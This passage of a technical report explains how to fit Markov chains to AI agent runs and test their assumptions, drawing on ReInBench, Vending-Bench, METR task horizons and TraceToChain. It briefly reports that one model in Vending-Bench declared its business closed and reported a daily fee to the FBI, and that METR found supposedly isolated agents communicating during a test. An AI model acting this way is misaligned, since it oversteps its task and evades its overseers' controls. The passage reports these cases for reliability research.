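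A team can take all errors that have lasted a given number of steps and calculate the share that end at the next step. If the current state is enough, this share should be roughly constant however long the errors have lasted. This test uses the full length of each error, whereas the second-order chain separates only the first step from the rest. If the share falls, each error may become harder to repair with time, or the easy errors may end early and leave the hard ones behind. Sojourn times alone can't show which is true.

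The team should also calculate the shares for recovery and failure separately at each error age. Suppose that *r* falls from 0.20 to 0.10 as an error ages while *b* rises from 0.05 to 0.15. A quarter of the remaining errors still end at each step, so the total sojourn time looks geometric even though old errors are three times as likely to lead to failure at each step. False alarms in the labels can have the opposite effect, making sojourn times look non-geometric when the current state is enough, because they add many one-step errors. Even a good fit to the sojourn times doesn't show how the agent behaves after a recovery.

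### Same state, different routes

A more direct check on the clean state compares agents that have repaired an error with agents that have never made one. If the fitted chain is right, agents that have repaired an error should take about 1,070 of the 3,571 clean steps in the refund rollouts and make about 32 errors in those steps. If a past error doubled the error rate for the rest of the episode, they would make about 64, a difference a team would almost certainly notice.

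Medical statisticians have developed formal versions of this comparison. *A hybrid landmark Aalen-Johansen estimator for transition probabilities* describes a test by Titman and Putter in which the analyst groups patients by their state at a chosen earlier time. Among patients who are now in the same state, the analyst then compares how often each group leaves it. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* instead includes the patient's history as an explanatory variable and tests whether it has an effect.

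Both methods detect only the kind of history the analyst thought to include. If an agent makes more errors for two steps after a repair and then returns to normal, comparing agents that have ever made a repair with those that have not may miss the change. *The Challenge of Time‐to‐Event Analysis for Multiple Events* found in simulations that tests based on explanatory variables of this kind do not detect every departure from memorylessness.

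A difference between routes to the same state does not show that the earlier error caused the later ones. Agents that have repaired an error are more likely to be working on tasks where errors are common, so they would err more often even if the earlier error had no effect on them. A single pooled chain is wrong under either explanation, but the remedies differ. Removing old errors from the conversation could help an agent whose past mistakes affect it, but it would not make a hard task easier.

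### Recovery in ReInBench

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded when errors began and ended in 1,259 runs that contained 1,403 errors. The agents recovered from 725 of those errors without help. The dataset, ReInBench, combines desktop and browser application tasks from the OSWorld benchmark with a separate set of web tasks.

| Tasks | Model | Runs | Errors | Recovered |
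|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 304 | 588 | 45.6% |
| OSWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 339 | 343 | 65.9% |
| OSWorld | Kimi K2.5 | 343 | 271 | 60.9% |
| OSWorld | All three | 986 | 1,202 | 54.8% |
| Web | GPT-5 | 273 | 201 | 32.8% |

Two language models annotated the runs independently, and three researchers then checked every label. They dated each recovery to the first step where the recorded state showed that the error, or the obstacle it had created, was gone. They counted repeated failed repairs as part of the same error, and a relapse after a confirmed recovery as a new error. In 172 of the 725 recoveries, the agent showed no sign of noticing its mistake.

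The dataset labels an error "not recovered" if it was still there when the recording stopped, even if the agent might have repaired it later. The 54.8 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of *r*/(*r* + *b*), and longer runs might have raised it. The gap between the two sets of tasks is also hard to interpret because the web runs used a different model and different agent software, and their records had no screenshots, which may have made some recoveries impossible to confirm.

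The median recovery took two steps on OSWorld and three on the web tasks, but the longest took 78 steps on OSWorld and 48 on the web tasks. A geometric distribution with a median of two steps requires at least a 29.3 percent chance of ending at each step, which leaves at most a 70.7 percent chance of continuing, because 0.707 × 0.707 = 0.5. At that rate, the probability that an error lasts 78 steps or more is 0.707⁷⁷, or about 3 × 10⁻¹². Among the 600 OSWorld recoveries with known start and end points, the chance that any lasts that long is less than one in 600 million. For the web tasks, the same calculation gives about 1 in 50,000 for a single recovery and 1 in 800 for the whole set of 66.

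A single contaminated state with fixed probabilities therefore does not fit these errors. A mislabelled run could explain one extreme value, but Duan and colleagues report long tails in both sets. A mixture of easy and hard errors would also produce long tails, so the tails do not prove that errors become harder to repair with time.

There is some direct evidence of such a mixture. Duan and colleagues built a system that predicts recovery from the task and up to five steps of the run, ending at the error. On unseen OSWorld tasks, it was right 74 to 77 percent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 56 to 67 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. If every error had the same chance of recovery, nothing known when the error occurred could improve on that guess. Part of the advantage may come from knowing how late in the run the error occurred, since late errors leave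 less time to recover.

The study also examined errors that followed an earlier recovery in the same run. Agents recovered from 76.0 percent of these errors when they were the same type as the earlier one (200 pairs) and from 47.5 percent when they were a different type (413 pairs). Duan and colleagues suggest that agents reuse what worked the first time. That would be memory in the strict sense, because a repaired error would still affect the run after the agent had returned to the clean state.

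But differences between types of error could produce the same numbers. If there were many types, and agents repaired half of them 87 percent of the time and the other half 17 percent of the time without any learning, the overall recovery rate would be 52 percent, as in ReInBench. An error that an agent had repaired would have an 84 percent chance of being one of the easier types, so the agent would repair the next error of that type 76 percent of the time. It would repair later errors of other types at about the average rate.

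The speed of recovery is better evidence of learning. When an agent recovered from both errors, the later recovery took no more steps than the earlier one in 79.4 percent of same-type pairs and 52.5 percent of different-type pairs. Two independent recoveries from the same geometric distribution with a median of two steps would give 59 to 67 percent, which is above 50 percent because ties count. Differences between error types can add ties, but they can't make the later recovery faster than the earlier one. Some of the excess among same-type pairs may come from excluding runs that ended before a slow second recovery finished, and counting ties separately would help show how much remains. The 200 pairs also contain less information than 200 separate runs, since a run with several recoveries contributes many pairs.

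Agents completed 60.0 percent of tasks when they recovered from all their annotated errors, 18.0 percent when they recovered from some, and 20.6 percent when they recovered from none. In the four-state chain, the last two figures would be zero, because an agent can't complete a task while it is contaminated. So some of these errors must have been harmless to the final result, or the agents repaired them in ways the records did not show. The completion rate may be higher after full recovery partly because agents both repair more errors and finish more often on easier tasks.

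### Experiments that plant errors in the history

An experimenter can separate the effect of past errors from the difficulty of the task by choosing the history the model sees. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common words. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge, and most models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet within 15 turns, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this part of the study, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

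The researchers then rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share of them was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an error carried forward in the total did not make later answers count as wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, three very large models that answered without a reasoning phase, were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history but also got worse after a flawed one.

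Even if only the latest answer mattered, accuracy would fall as the share of wrong answers rose, because the latest answer would be wrong more often. This result therefore does not by itself require memory of more than one step. In a follow-up that provides better evidence, Sinha and colleagues showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns, and it kept going for longer when it saw fewer of them. Older turns therefore seem to have done some harm, although the shorter text may also have helped.

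Reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, did not show the effect in this experiment. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only wrong answers as after a history of correct ones. The software deleted their earlier working between turns, and in the working that Sinha and colleagues inspected, the models did not refer back to their previous answers. Telling ordinary models to think step by step did not remove the effect, and telling them to recheck the total gave mixed results. The difficulty of each step may also matter. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), Qwen3 models from the same size range kept count when a counter went up by one at each turn.

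Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, found that past errors can affect reasoning models too. They gave 11 such models a problem together with one or two wrong solutions, and told them to check each solution before writing their own. Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percent. On ten problems from a mathematics competition, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell from 65 percent with no wrong solution to 41 percent with one and 30 percent with two. GPT-5 lost much less, at most about 6 percentage points on any of the four sets of competition problems.

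Labelling the solution as wrong did not remove the effect. This resembles an agent that has found its mistake but still has the mistaken work in its conversation. The running-total experiment did not cover that situation because nobody corrected the planted answers. The two studies may disagree about reasoning models because the wrong solutions in Cheng and colleagues' experiment addressed the same problem the model had to solve, while each turn of the running total brought a new sum. The wrong solutions also came from a fixed group of strong models, not from the model's own earlier steps.

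Sinha and colleagues read descriptions of failed agent runs on more realistic tasks and looked for cases in which an agent kept repeating its earlier mistakes. They estimate that this happened in about 20 percent of failures on GAIA, a set of general assistant tasks, 33 percent on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48 percent on the household simulation ALFWorld. A hard task can also make an agent repeat a mistake, so these figures are better read as upper limits on the role of memory in those failures.

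### Two kinds of error, watched for five steps

A mixture of easy and hard errors can make a forecast badly wrong even when each error is memoryless. Suppose an agent repairs half of its errors with a probability of 0.5 per step and the other half with a probability of 0.02, while *b* is 0.05 for both. It eventually recovers from 0.5/0.55, or 91 percent, of the easy errors and 0.02/0.07, or 29 percent, of the hard ones, for an average of 60 percent.

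A team that follows each error for only five steps sees the agent recover from 49 percent of them and fail on 15 percent, while 36 percent remain open. Dividing recoveries by contaminated steps gives *r* = 0.16, so the chain predicts eventual recovery from 0.16/0.21, or 76 percent. This prediction is too high because the chain treats the open errors like any others, although 97 percent of them are hard and the agent will recover from only 30 percent of them.

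| Steps watched after the error | Recovered | Failed | Still open | Predicted eventual recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 15% | 36% | 76% |
| 10 | 53% | 23% | 24% | 70% |
| 20 | 56% | 32% | 12% | 64% |
| 50 | 59% | 39% | 1% | 60% |

Counting only the observed moves from stopped rollouts does not prevent this mistake, because the recovery rate drops from 26 percent at the first step to 4 percent at the fifth.

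The tests would probably show that the current state is not enough. Within the five steps, recovery is 26 percent at the first step and 11 percent over the other four. A sample of about 85 errors has an 80 percent chance of showing such a difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. Estimating the true recovery rate is harder, because hard errors account for only about four recoveries per 100 errors in the sample.

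The mistake also makes the survival forecast too high. With *q* at 0.03 and no completion state, the chain fitted to five steps predicts a mean of 160 steps to failure, but the true mean is 103.

### Repairs and what they cost in data

If agents behave differently after a repair, the team can keep "recovered" as a separate state. This adds two probabilities, and the refund rollouts contain about 1,070 steps for estimating them. Splitting the contaminated state into two kinds of error adds three probabilities, because each kind needs its own *q*, *r* and *b*. The 21 failures are then divided between two estimates of *b*. If only five are of one kind, the standard error of its *b* is about 45 percent of the estimate, compared with 21 percent before the split.

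With a higher-order chain, the team doesn't have to choose which part of the past to keep, but the chain grows quickly with its order. According to *Learning the Markov order of paths in a network* (2020), a chain of order *k* with |*V*| states has |*V*|ᵏ × (|*V*| − 1) free probabilities. With 20 states, that is 380 at order one, 7,600 at order two and 152,000 at order three. The refund agent's chain has only 4, 8 and 16, because so many of its moves are impossible. Singer and colleagues explain that any chain of order *k* can be treated as first-order if each state represents a sequence of the last *k* states, so the fundamental matrix still applies.

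When recovery depends on the age of the error, a simpler solution is to add states that record the age, such as "contaminated for one step", "contaminated for two steps" and so on up to "five or more". Each extra state adds two probabilities to estimate, with fewer errors to estimate them from than the state before. Of 1,000 errors in the example, 690 last into the second step and 395 into the fifth. With five such states, the model fitted to data from five steps predicts eventual recovery from 66 percent of errors instead of 76 percent. This forecast is still too high because the last state keeps the recovery rate of the fifth step forever, while the true rate continues to fall towards 2 percent.

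A *semi-Markov model* lets the length of each stay in a state follow any distribution. When the stay ends, the agent moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the state it leaves. Calculations remain simple. In the example, 40 percent of errors end in failure, so an agent that never finishes its task goes through an average of 2.5 rounds of clean work followed by an error. A round averages 33.3 clean steps and 8.1 contaminated ones, which gives the true mean of 103 steps. *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework* uses a semi-Markov model because the data failed a test of memorylessness.

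The drawback of a semi-Markov model is that the team must estimate the distribution of error lengths. The team can estimate a separate probability for each length, which requires data on many errors, or fit a curve with one or two extra parameters, which requires less data but makes the forecast for long errors depend on the choice of curve. Either way, most of the data will cover short errors. The model also ignores everything before the current stay, so it treats an agent's fifth error like its first. If the comparison of routes shows that earlier errors matter, the team still has to add them to the state.

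Following errors for longer may take less work than any of these changes. In the example, the ordinary four-state chain gives the correct 60 percent once the team watches each error for up to 50 steps. The team then has to observe an average of 7.9 contaminated steps per error instead of 3.1, but the chain needs no extra parameters. As with the visible and unnoticed errors, the 60 percent figure holds only for the same mixture, and the timing is still wrong.

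## Testing whether the probabilities stay the same

A chain fitted to a batch of test episodes has one value each for *q*, *r*, *b* and *g*. A forecast made with those values assumes that they hold throughout an episode, for every task, and in deployment as well as in the test. Each of these assumptions can fail while the others hold. For example, an agent may err as often at its last step as at its first, but ten times as often on tax forms as on address changes. Even careful tests of the first two assumptions provide little evidence about whether the values will hold after the agent's model is changed.

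### Early steps against late steps

To compare early steps with late ones, a team counts the moves in each stretch separately. Suppose the refund agent's 200 rollouts split as follows at step 10:

| State and stretch | To clean | To contaminated | To failed | To complete | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Clean**, steps 1–10 | 1,418 | 30 | 0 | 76 | 1,524 |
| **Clean**, later steps | 1,867 | 77 | 0 | 103 | 2,047 |
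| **Contaminated**, steps 1–10 | 18 | 60 | 3 | 0 | 81 |
| **Contaminated**, later steps | 68 | 261 | 18 | 0 | 347 |

The error rate is 2.0 percent in the first ten steps and 3.8 percent afterwards. Anderson and Goodman's 1957 chi-squared test checks whether chance could explain this gap. If both stretches had the same probabilities, the team would expect 1,524 × 107/3,571, or 45.7, early errors, but it observed 30. For each cell in the two clean rows, the team squares the difference between the observed and expected counts and divides by the expected count, then adds the results to get 9.7. With *m* possible moves and *T* stretches, the test has (*m* − 1)(*T* − 1) degrees of freedom, which is two here. Constant probabilities would produce a value this high in about one of every 130 samples.

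The same calculation for the contaminated state gives 0.5, which is unremarkable. But only four early failures were expected, so this part of the test had little power to detect a change in *b*. *Central Limit Theorems for Transition Probabilities of Controlled Markov Chains* (2025) shows, for the related test of a table against fixed probabilities, that the results for different states are independent in large samples. Adding the two results gives 10.2 with four degrees of freedom, and chance alone would produce a total at least this large in about one in 27 samples. Testing each state separately is better because the combined test makes a clear change in one state harder to detect.

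If the late error rate is real and persists, the mean time to failure in a continuing deployment is about 160 steps instead of the 190 from the pooled table. The test doesn't show why the rate rose (lasting effects of earlier errors are one possibility), and it can't detect a change that begins after the longest rollout ends.

Another possible reason is that the late stretch contains only episodes that were still running after step 10. Suppose half of the tasks are easy and half are hard. At each clean step, an easy task has a 15 percent chance of completion and a 1 percent chance of error, while a hard task has a 3 percent chance of completion and a 4 percent chance of error. Ignoring the time spent on repairs, the pooled error rate is 2.9 percent in the first ten steps and 3.8 percent later. The rate rises because most of the easy tasks have finished, even though neither kind has become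 harder. The bias goes the other way when the hard tasks end first because the agent fails on them.

One way to deal with this is to count early and late steps separately for each task. Another is to follow a fixed group of episodes. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed group to study how well the opening turns of a run predict failure. Its 63,657 coding runs all reached at least ten turns, so the same runs appear at each checkpoint up to turn ten. A fixed group works less well for *b*, because an episode that reached step 20 can't have failed in its first ten steps.

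Labeling errors too late can also make the error rate appear to rise during a run. *TrajAudit* (2026) is an automatic tool for finding the decisive error in coding runs. Of the errors that it misplaced, it put 81 percent too late, by an average of 14.5 steps. Its accuracy was 19 to 26 percent for errors in the first fifth of a run and 54 to 57 percent for those near the middle. A team that relied on such a tool would record early errors as late ones and might wrongly conclude that its agent gets worse with time.

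### When coding agents make their decisive error

Zhao and colleagues annotated failed coding runs and found that half had made their decisive error by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that the decisive step came a median of 28 percent of the way through 47 coding runs, and the point of no return came a median of six steps later.

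The length of a failed run includes the steps an agent takes after its fatal mistake, so mistakes that fall early as a percentage of the run do not show that agents are most at risk near the start. Only 18 percent of the failed runs in the study by Zhao and colleagues stopped soon after the fatal mistake, and agents that tried to fix the wrong problem typically went on for another 21 steps. If agents continued for twice as long after their fatal mistakes, those mistakes would fall at an earlier percentage of the run, even with the same error rate.

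A better measure divides the number of decisive errors in a stretch by the number of steps at which one could still have happened, including steps in successful runs. The published totals allow a rough estimate. The 1,794 runs contain about 63,000 steps. The 1,184 failed runs average 42 steps, which leaves an average of about 22 for the successful ones. The decisive error comes at step 11.9 on average. From these figures, the rate of decisive errors is about 5.5 percent per step over the first seven steps and 3.5 percent afterwards.

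So the rate seems to fall, though by much less than the raw timing suggests. It may not fall for any particular agent and task, because the runs pool 89 tasks and 21 pairings of a model with its agent software. Runs on hard tasks tend to reach their decisive error early, so the remaining runs are mostly on easier tasks, and that alone would lower the pooled rate.

### A full memory and a failing business

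A gradual change may be hard to see in runs of 27 steps. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) uses longer runs, in which agents operate a simulated vending machine for up to 2,000 messages, ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee of $2. Every model went wrong in some of its five runs, often after the agent assumed that a delivery had arrived on the morning it was due, found nothing to stock, and tried to solve a problem that did not exist. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

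The agents saw only the most recent 30,000 tokens (word fragments) of their history. If a full memory caused the failures, sales should have stopped around the time the memory filled. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the memory filled after 51 days on average, but sales stopped after 102. For the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, sales stopped after 8 days, before the memory filled at 32. Across nine models, the correlation between the time the memory filled and the time sales stopped was 0.167.

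This is weak evidence against a sudden jump in risk when the memory fills, because with nine data points the 95 percent interval for the correlation runs from about −0.56 to 0.75. The averages also seem to treat the end of a recording as the end of sales, since the single human player's figure is 67 days, the full length of the session. A stronger test would count each model's days of normal trading before and after the memory filled, and compare how often sales stopped per day in the two periods.

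The length of the history may still matter. When Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini different amounts of memory, it did worse with more memory. The risk per step could therefore rise while the memory fills and then level off, and the comparison of averages would not show this pattern.

The delivery mistake suggests another reason why risk per step could vary. An agent can make this mistake only while it is waiting for an order, so its error rate may be constant per order but vary from message to message. An agent that orders stock less often as the run goes on would then appear to improve.

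These were models from early 2025. *AutoVend* (2026) describes several newer business simulations, including Vending-Bench 2, which lasts a simulated year, and notes that these benchmarks mainly score the accumulated economic result. A final balance does not show when an agent began to fail, so testing stationarity requires the daily records.

### The half-life of an agent

The best-known claim that agents fail at a constant rate comes from a different kind of data. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research organisation METR tested models on tasks that take people from seconds to hours. It fitted a curve of each model's success rate against the time people take, and reported the model's *50 percent horizon*, the task length in human time at which the curve predicts that the model succeeds half the time.

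Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that these curves come from a constant hazard for each minute a person would need to do the task. The probability of success on a task of *t* minutes is then e^(−*λt*), so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. The 50 percent horizon works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. With a constant hazard, the ratio of the 50 percent horizon to the 80 percent horizon is ln 0.5 / ln 0.8, or about 3.1.

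The measured ratios are higher. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, a ratio of 3.9, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. METR's paper reports ratios of 4 to 6 across models. For the much newer Claude Mythos Preview, METR gives at least 16 hours and about 3.1 hours, a ratio of at least 5.2, although it regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable. A high ratio means success declines more slowly on long tasks than a constant hazard predicts. After other analysts fitted more flexible curves, Ord concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that agents probably don't have a constant hazard.

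But neither the original claim nor the revision shows how the risk changes within an episode. METR fits a *log-logistic* curve, an S-shape on a logarithmic time axis, whatever the data look like. If that curve matched a constant-hazard curve in height and slope at the 50 percent point, it would give a ratio of 2.7, while the constant-hazard curve gives 3.1. The time axis also shows how long different tasks take people, and a two-hour task is not the first half of a four-hour one. METR's data don't include the same task at two different lengths or record the step at which an agent went wrong.

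The most serious problem is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Ord pointed out in a footnote to his first paper that a mixture of tasks, each with its own constant hazard, would look like a falling hazard. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if the ratio of the two horizons on METR's curve is 4 or more, such a mixture can reproduce the whole curve. So can a mixture of tasks on which the hazard rises. More data of the same kind would not distinguish these explanations, because they all predict the same curve.

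Repeated runs of the same task can help to show whether the hazard changes during a task or only differs between tasks. If a task of length *t* has a constant hazard *λ*, the chance that two independent runs both succeed is e^(−*λt*) × e^(−*λt*) = e^(−2*λt*), the same as the chance that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same hazard. This equality still holds after averaging over tasks, provided that long tasks have the same mix of hazards as short ones. The horizon for two successes out of two should then be half the ordinary horizon, and the horizon for four out of four should be a quarter of it. The horizons should shrink by more than this if the hazard falls during a task, and by less if it rises.

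In METR's data, the horizon for four successes out of four was on average 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary one, according to a calculation by Merlet Echavarría that Ruiqi Zhao cites. A constant hazard would make it 4 times shorter. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the evidence pointed to a rising hazard. In the second release, that evidence depended on the source of the human times, and it disappeared for all ten leading models when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

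A rising hazard in human minutes could mean that agents get worse as they work, or that a task that takes a person twice as long is more than twice as hard for an agent. Ruiqi Zhao says that only experiments with the same task at several lengths could show which explanation is right. Neither horizon ratio is therefore a good reason to make *q* or *b* vary with the step number.

### Easy tasks and hard tasks

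Differences between tasks are much easier to demonstrate than changes over time. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied programs for predicting whether an agent will fail. Researchers usually score such programs by how often they give a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. In one of their examples, an agent attempted two coding tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses only these two success rates scores 0.9 on all 20 runs together, but 0.5 within each task, because it gives every attempt at a task the same risk score.

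The same thing happens on a large scale. In 80,036 coding runs, a predictor that used only the model's failure rate on the task scored 0.945. A predictor that used the first five turns of the run scored 0.686, and only 0.543 when it had to distinguish runs by the same model on the same task. In a separate collection of assistant tasks, differences between combinations of model and task accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in outcomes.

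A pooled chain ignores differences in failure rates between tasks. Suppose an agent fails with probability 0.001 per step on half of its tasks and 0.02 per step on the other half, and that neither probability changes during a task. A team tests the agent on an equal mix of the two kinds of task, running each task for up to 20 steps. It divides the total number of failures by the total number of steps and estimates a failure probability of about 0.0097 per step.

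| Steps | Pooled forecast | True average | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 82% | 82% | 98% | 67% |
| 50 | 62% | 66% | 95% | 36% |
| 100 | 38% | 52% | 90% | 13% |
| 200 | 14% | 42% | 82% | 2% |
| 500 | 1% | 30% | 61% | 0% |

The forecast is necessarily right at 20 steps. At 200 steps it predicts 14 percent survival, but the true average across the fleet is 42 percent, because by then almost all the surviving agents are on easy tasks. For a customer whose tasks are all hard, the forecast is far too high, since only 2 percent of those deployments survive.

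The 14 percent would be correct for a deployment of 200 steps in which the agent gets a new task, drawn at random, every 20 steps. The agent would then work through ten tasks with an 82 percent chance of surviving each, and 0.82 to the tenth power is about 14 percent. A team therefore needs to know how long the agent will stay with one kind of task to judge whether the pooled forecast is wrong.

Testing early steps against late ones would rarely reveal this mixture, because the pooled hazard falls only from 1.05 percent at the first step to about 0.87 percent by step 20. The team would need about 20,000 test runs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference between the first ten steps and the next ten. Running about 300 tasks twice each would give a similar chance of detecting that the second run tends to fail on the same tasks as the first. When each task has many runs, the chi-squared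 test can also compare tasks instead of stretches.

### From the test to the deployment

Even a chain that passes both comparisons describes only the agent, tasks and conditions of the test. A change in the mix of tasks is the easiest to correct for, if the team has separate estimates for each type of task. Using the figures in the table, if the share of hard tasks rises from 50 percent in the test to 80 percent in deployment, predicted survival at 200 steps falls from 42 percent to 18 percent. A pooled chain predicts 14 percent for either mix.

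A new model can change every probability in the table, and so can new software around the same model. In Zhao and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 19 percent of the tasks with one set of agent software and 40 percent with another. The effect of a change may also be hard to predict. Backlund and Petersson expected the vending machine's daily fee to matter, but removing it did not increase GPT-4o mini's sales, apparently because the agent got stuck waiting for the next day.

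Hostile users can also make the probabilities in deployment differ from those measured in a test. Suppose one incoming message in a thousand contains wording that always makes the agent err. In an ordinary test, such messages add 0.1 percentage points to *q*. An attacker who discovers the wording can send it every time, and *q* is then close to 1 for that attacker's messages. An average over ordinary customers does not predict this increase. The team needs a separate test in which people try to make the agent fail, and the resulting probabilities describe those particular attackers.

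The last difference concerns many episodes at once. A chain describes one episode, and a forecast for a fleet usually multiplies the results as though the episodes were independent. If each of 100 agents has a 10 percent chance of failing in a given month and the failures are independent, it is practically impossible for 50 to fail together. But if all the failures come from an outage at a shared supplier, which happens in one month out of ten, all 100 fail in that month. The average failure rate is the same in both cases, so testing one agent at a time can't distinguish them. Even tests that appear separate may not be independent. METR reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during a test.

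### What to do about probabilities that differ

The simplest remedy is to *stratify*, which means fitting a separate table for each group of tasks. The groups should reflect difficulty more than subject. In *LiveClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of assistant tasks, the subject area explained 9.6 percent of the variation in strong models' results, while the sources of complexity in a task, such as dependence on several services, explained 18.6 percent. *LiveClawBench* also sorts its tasks into three levels of difficulty, for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report failure rates of 31, 71 and 96 percent. Another model's results can also guide the grouping. When two models each attempted the same 500 coding tasks ten times, their success rates on each task had a correlation of 0.86.

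As with splitting the contaminated state, each extra group leaves fewer failures for each estimate of *b*. If the chi-squared test shows no difference between groups in the contaminated rows, it may be better to let only *q* vary between groups and use the same *r* and *b* for all of them.

With more than a few relevant features, a regression uses the data better than separate tables. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) gives a suitable model, in which *h* is the hazard for agent *i* at step *t*:

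log(*h*/(1 − *h*)) = *α*ₜ + *β*₁*x*₁ + *β*₂*x*₂ + …

Each *x* is a *covariate*, a feature of the agent or its conditions, and its *β* measures how strongly that feature raises or lowers the risk. The term *α*ₜ can differ at each step. A team can fit one such model to errors from the clean state and others to the remaining moves. If a version with a single *α* fits almost as well, there is little reason to let the probabilities change with time after accounting for the measured differences between tasks.

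To account for features it did not record, the team needs a *mixture model*. This model assumes, say, two kinds of task with unknown hazards, and the team estimates both hazards and the share of each kind. Repeated attempts at the same tasks make this possible, for the reasons given above. In the example, the mixture would give the right forecast of 42 percent, but that forecast depends almost entirely on the hazard of the easy tasks. The agent fails only about twice in 100 runs of 20 steps on easy tasks, so the long-run forecast is much less certain than the total number of failures suggests.

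If the probabilities change within an episode even after these corrections, the team can use one table for the first ten steps and another for the rest. The team then calculates survival by multiplying the matrix powers for the two stretches, and in a long deployment the result depends almost entirely on the second table.

After a change of model, tools or customers, the team should count transitions again. The old counts can still serve as a Dirichlet prior, perhaps at a tenth of their weight, so that new data soon outweigh them. Tracking errors as well as failures helps too. In a continuing deployment, about 600 labelled steps would usually be enough to detect a doubling of *q* from 3 to 6 percent. Detecting a doubling of *b* from 5 to 10 percent would take more than 4,000, because the agent spends only about a tenth of its time in the contaminated state.

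## What published attempts to fit chains to agent traces have shown

Labelling rollouts and testing the two assumptions by hand takes weeks, and several groups have tried to automate the work. The most complete attempt is TraceToChain, software presented in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*. It turns recorded runs into an absorbing chain and tests whether the chain fits well enough to use, but so far it has been validated only on simulated runs. Other groups have fitted simpler models to real runs, mostly to predict an agent's next action or flag runs that are likely to fail.

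### From raw steps to a fitted chain

TraceToChain works in six stages.

1. It turns each step into a list of numbers. Either fixed rules record facts such as the type of tool and any error code, or a language model converts the agent's written reasoning into numbers.

2. It groups similar steps into states. Every step starts as its own group, and the software repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds least to the spread within groups. It keeps the number of groups that separates the steps most cleanly.

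3. It counts the moves between states, and from each state to success or failure, and adds one pseudo-count to every possible outcome.

4. It fits a second-order chain to the same runs and rejects the first-order chain if the second-order one has the lower AIC.

5. It compares predicted and observed success times with a *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. This test finds the largest gap between two cumulative curves, here the share of all successes that have arrived by each step. The software rejects the chain if a gap that large would arise by chance less than 5 percent of the time.

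6. It attaches 95 percent intervals to the probabilities, once from the Dirichlet posterior and once by resampling whole runs.

If the chain fails either test, the paper advises against using the chain's reliability figures until the team has found better states or a richer model.

The grouping in stage 2 produces states such as planning, calling a tool and retrying, which describe what the agent is doing rather than whether its work is clean or contaminated. At step 3 of the refund episode, the agent calculated a refund from the wrong prices, and the software would probably group that step with correct calculations. A chain built from these states therefore gives no estimate of *q* or *r*. It may also fail the memory test, because agents with and without a hidden error share a state.

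Across seven example chains, the median interval for a transition probability was about 11 percentage points wide, and the widest was 34. For one rarely visited state, the published figures imply one success in 27 visits, and the pseudo-count raises the estimated success rate from 3.7 to 5.7 percent. The quicker version of the resampling keeps the groups from stage 2 fixed. Regrouping the steps each time gives wider intervals because the choice of states is uncertain too.

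The success-time test measures only when successful runs succeed, so it can miss differences in how often agents succeed. For example, two agents might each have a single working state. At each step, the first has a 5 percent chance of succeeding and a 5 percent chance of failing, while the second has a 9 percent chance of succeeding and a 1 percent chance of failing. Their success times have exactly the same distribution, but the first agent succeeds half the time and the second 90 percent of the time.

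### One distribution behind three benchmark scores

Benchmarks report passᵏ, the chance that all of *k* attempts succeed, and pass@*k*, the chance that at least one does. Some also plot the share of runs that have succeeded by each step. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* derives all three from the distribution of the time to success.

The chance of success by step *d* is the sum of the chances of succeeding at each step up to *d*. It is the same completion rate that the fundamental matrix gave for different step limits. If *R* is the chance that one attempt succeeds and attempts are independent, then

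passᵏ = *R*ᵏ and pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *R*)ᵏ.

The paper sets *R* to the chance of eventual success, which is 89.3 percent in the running example. A benchmark with a step limit measures success by that limit instead, and this changes the scores a great deal:

| Step limit | One attempt succeeds | At least one of five succeeds | All five succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 58.1% | 98.7% | 6.6% |
| 50 | 82.6% | 99.98% | 38% |
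| None | 89.3% | 99.999% | 57% |

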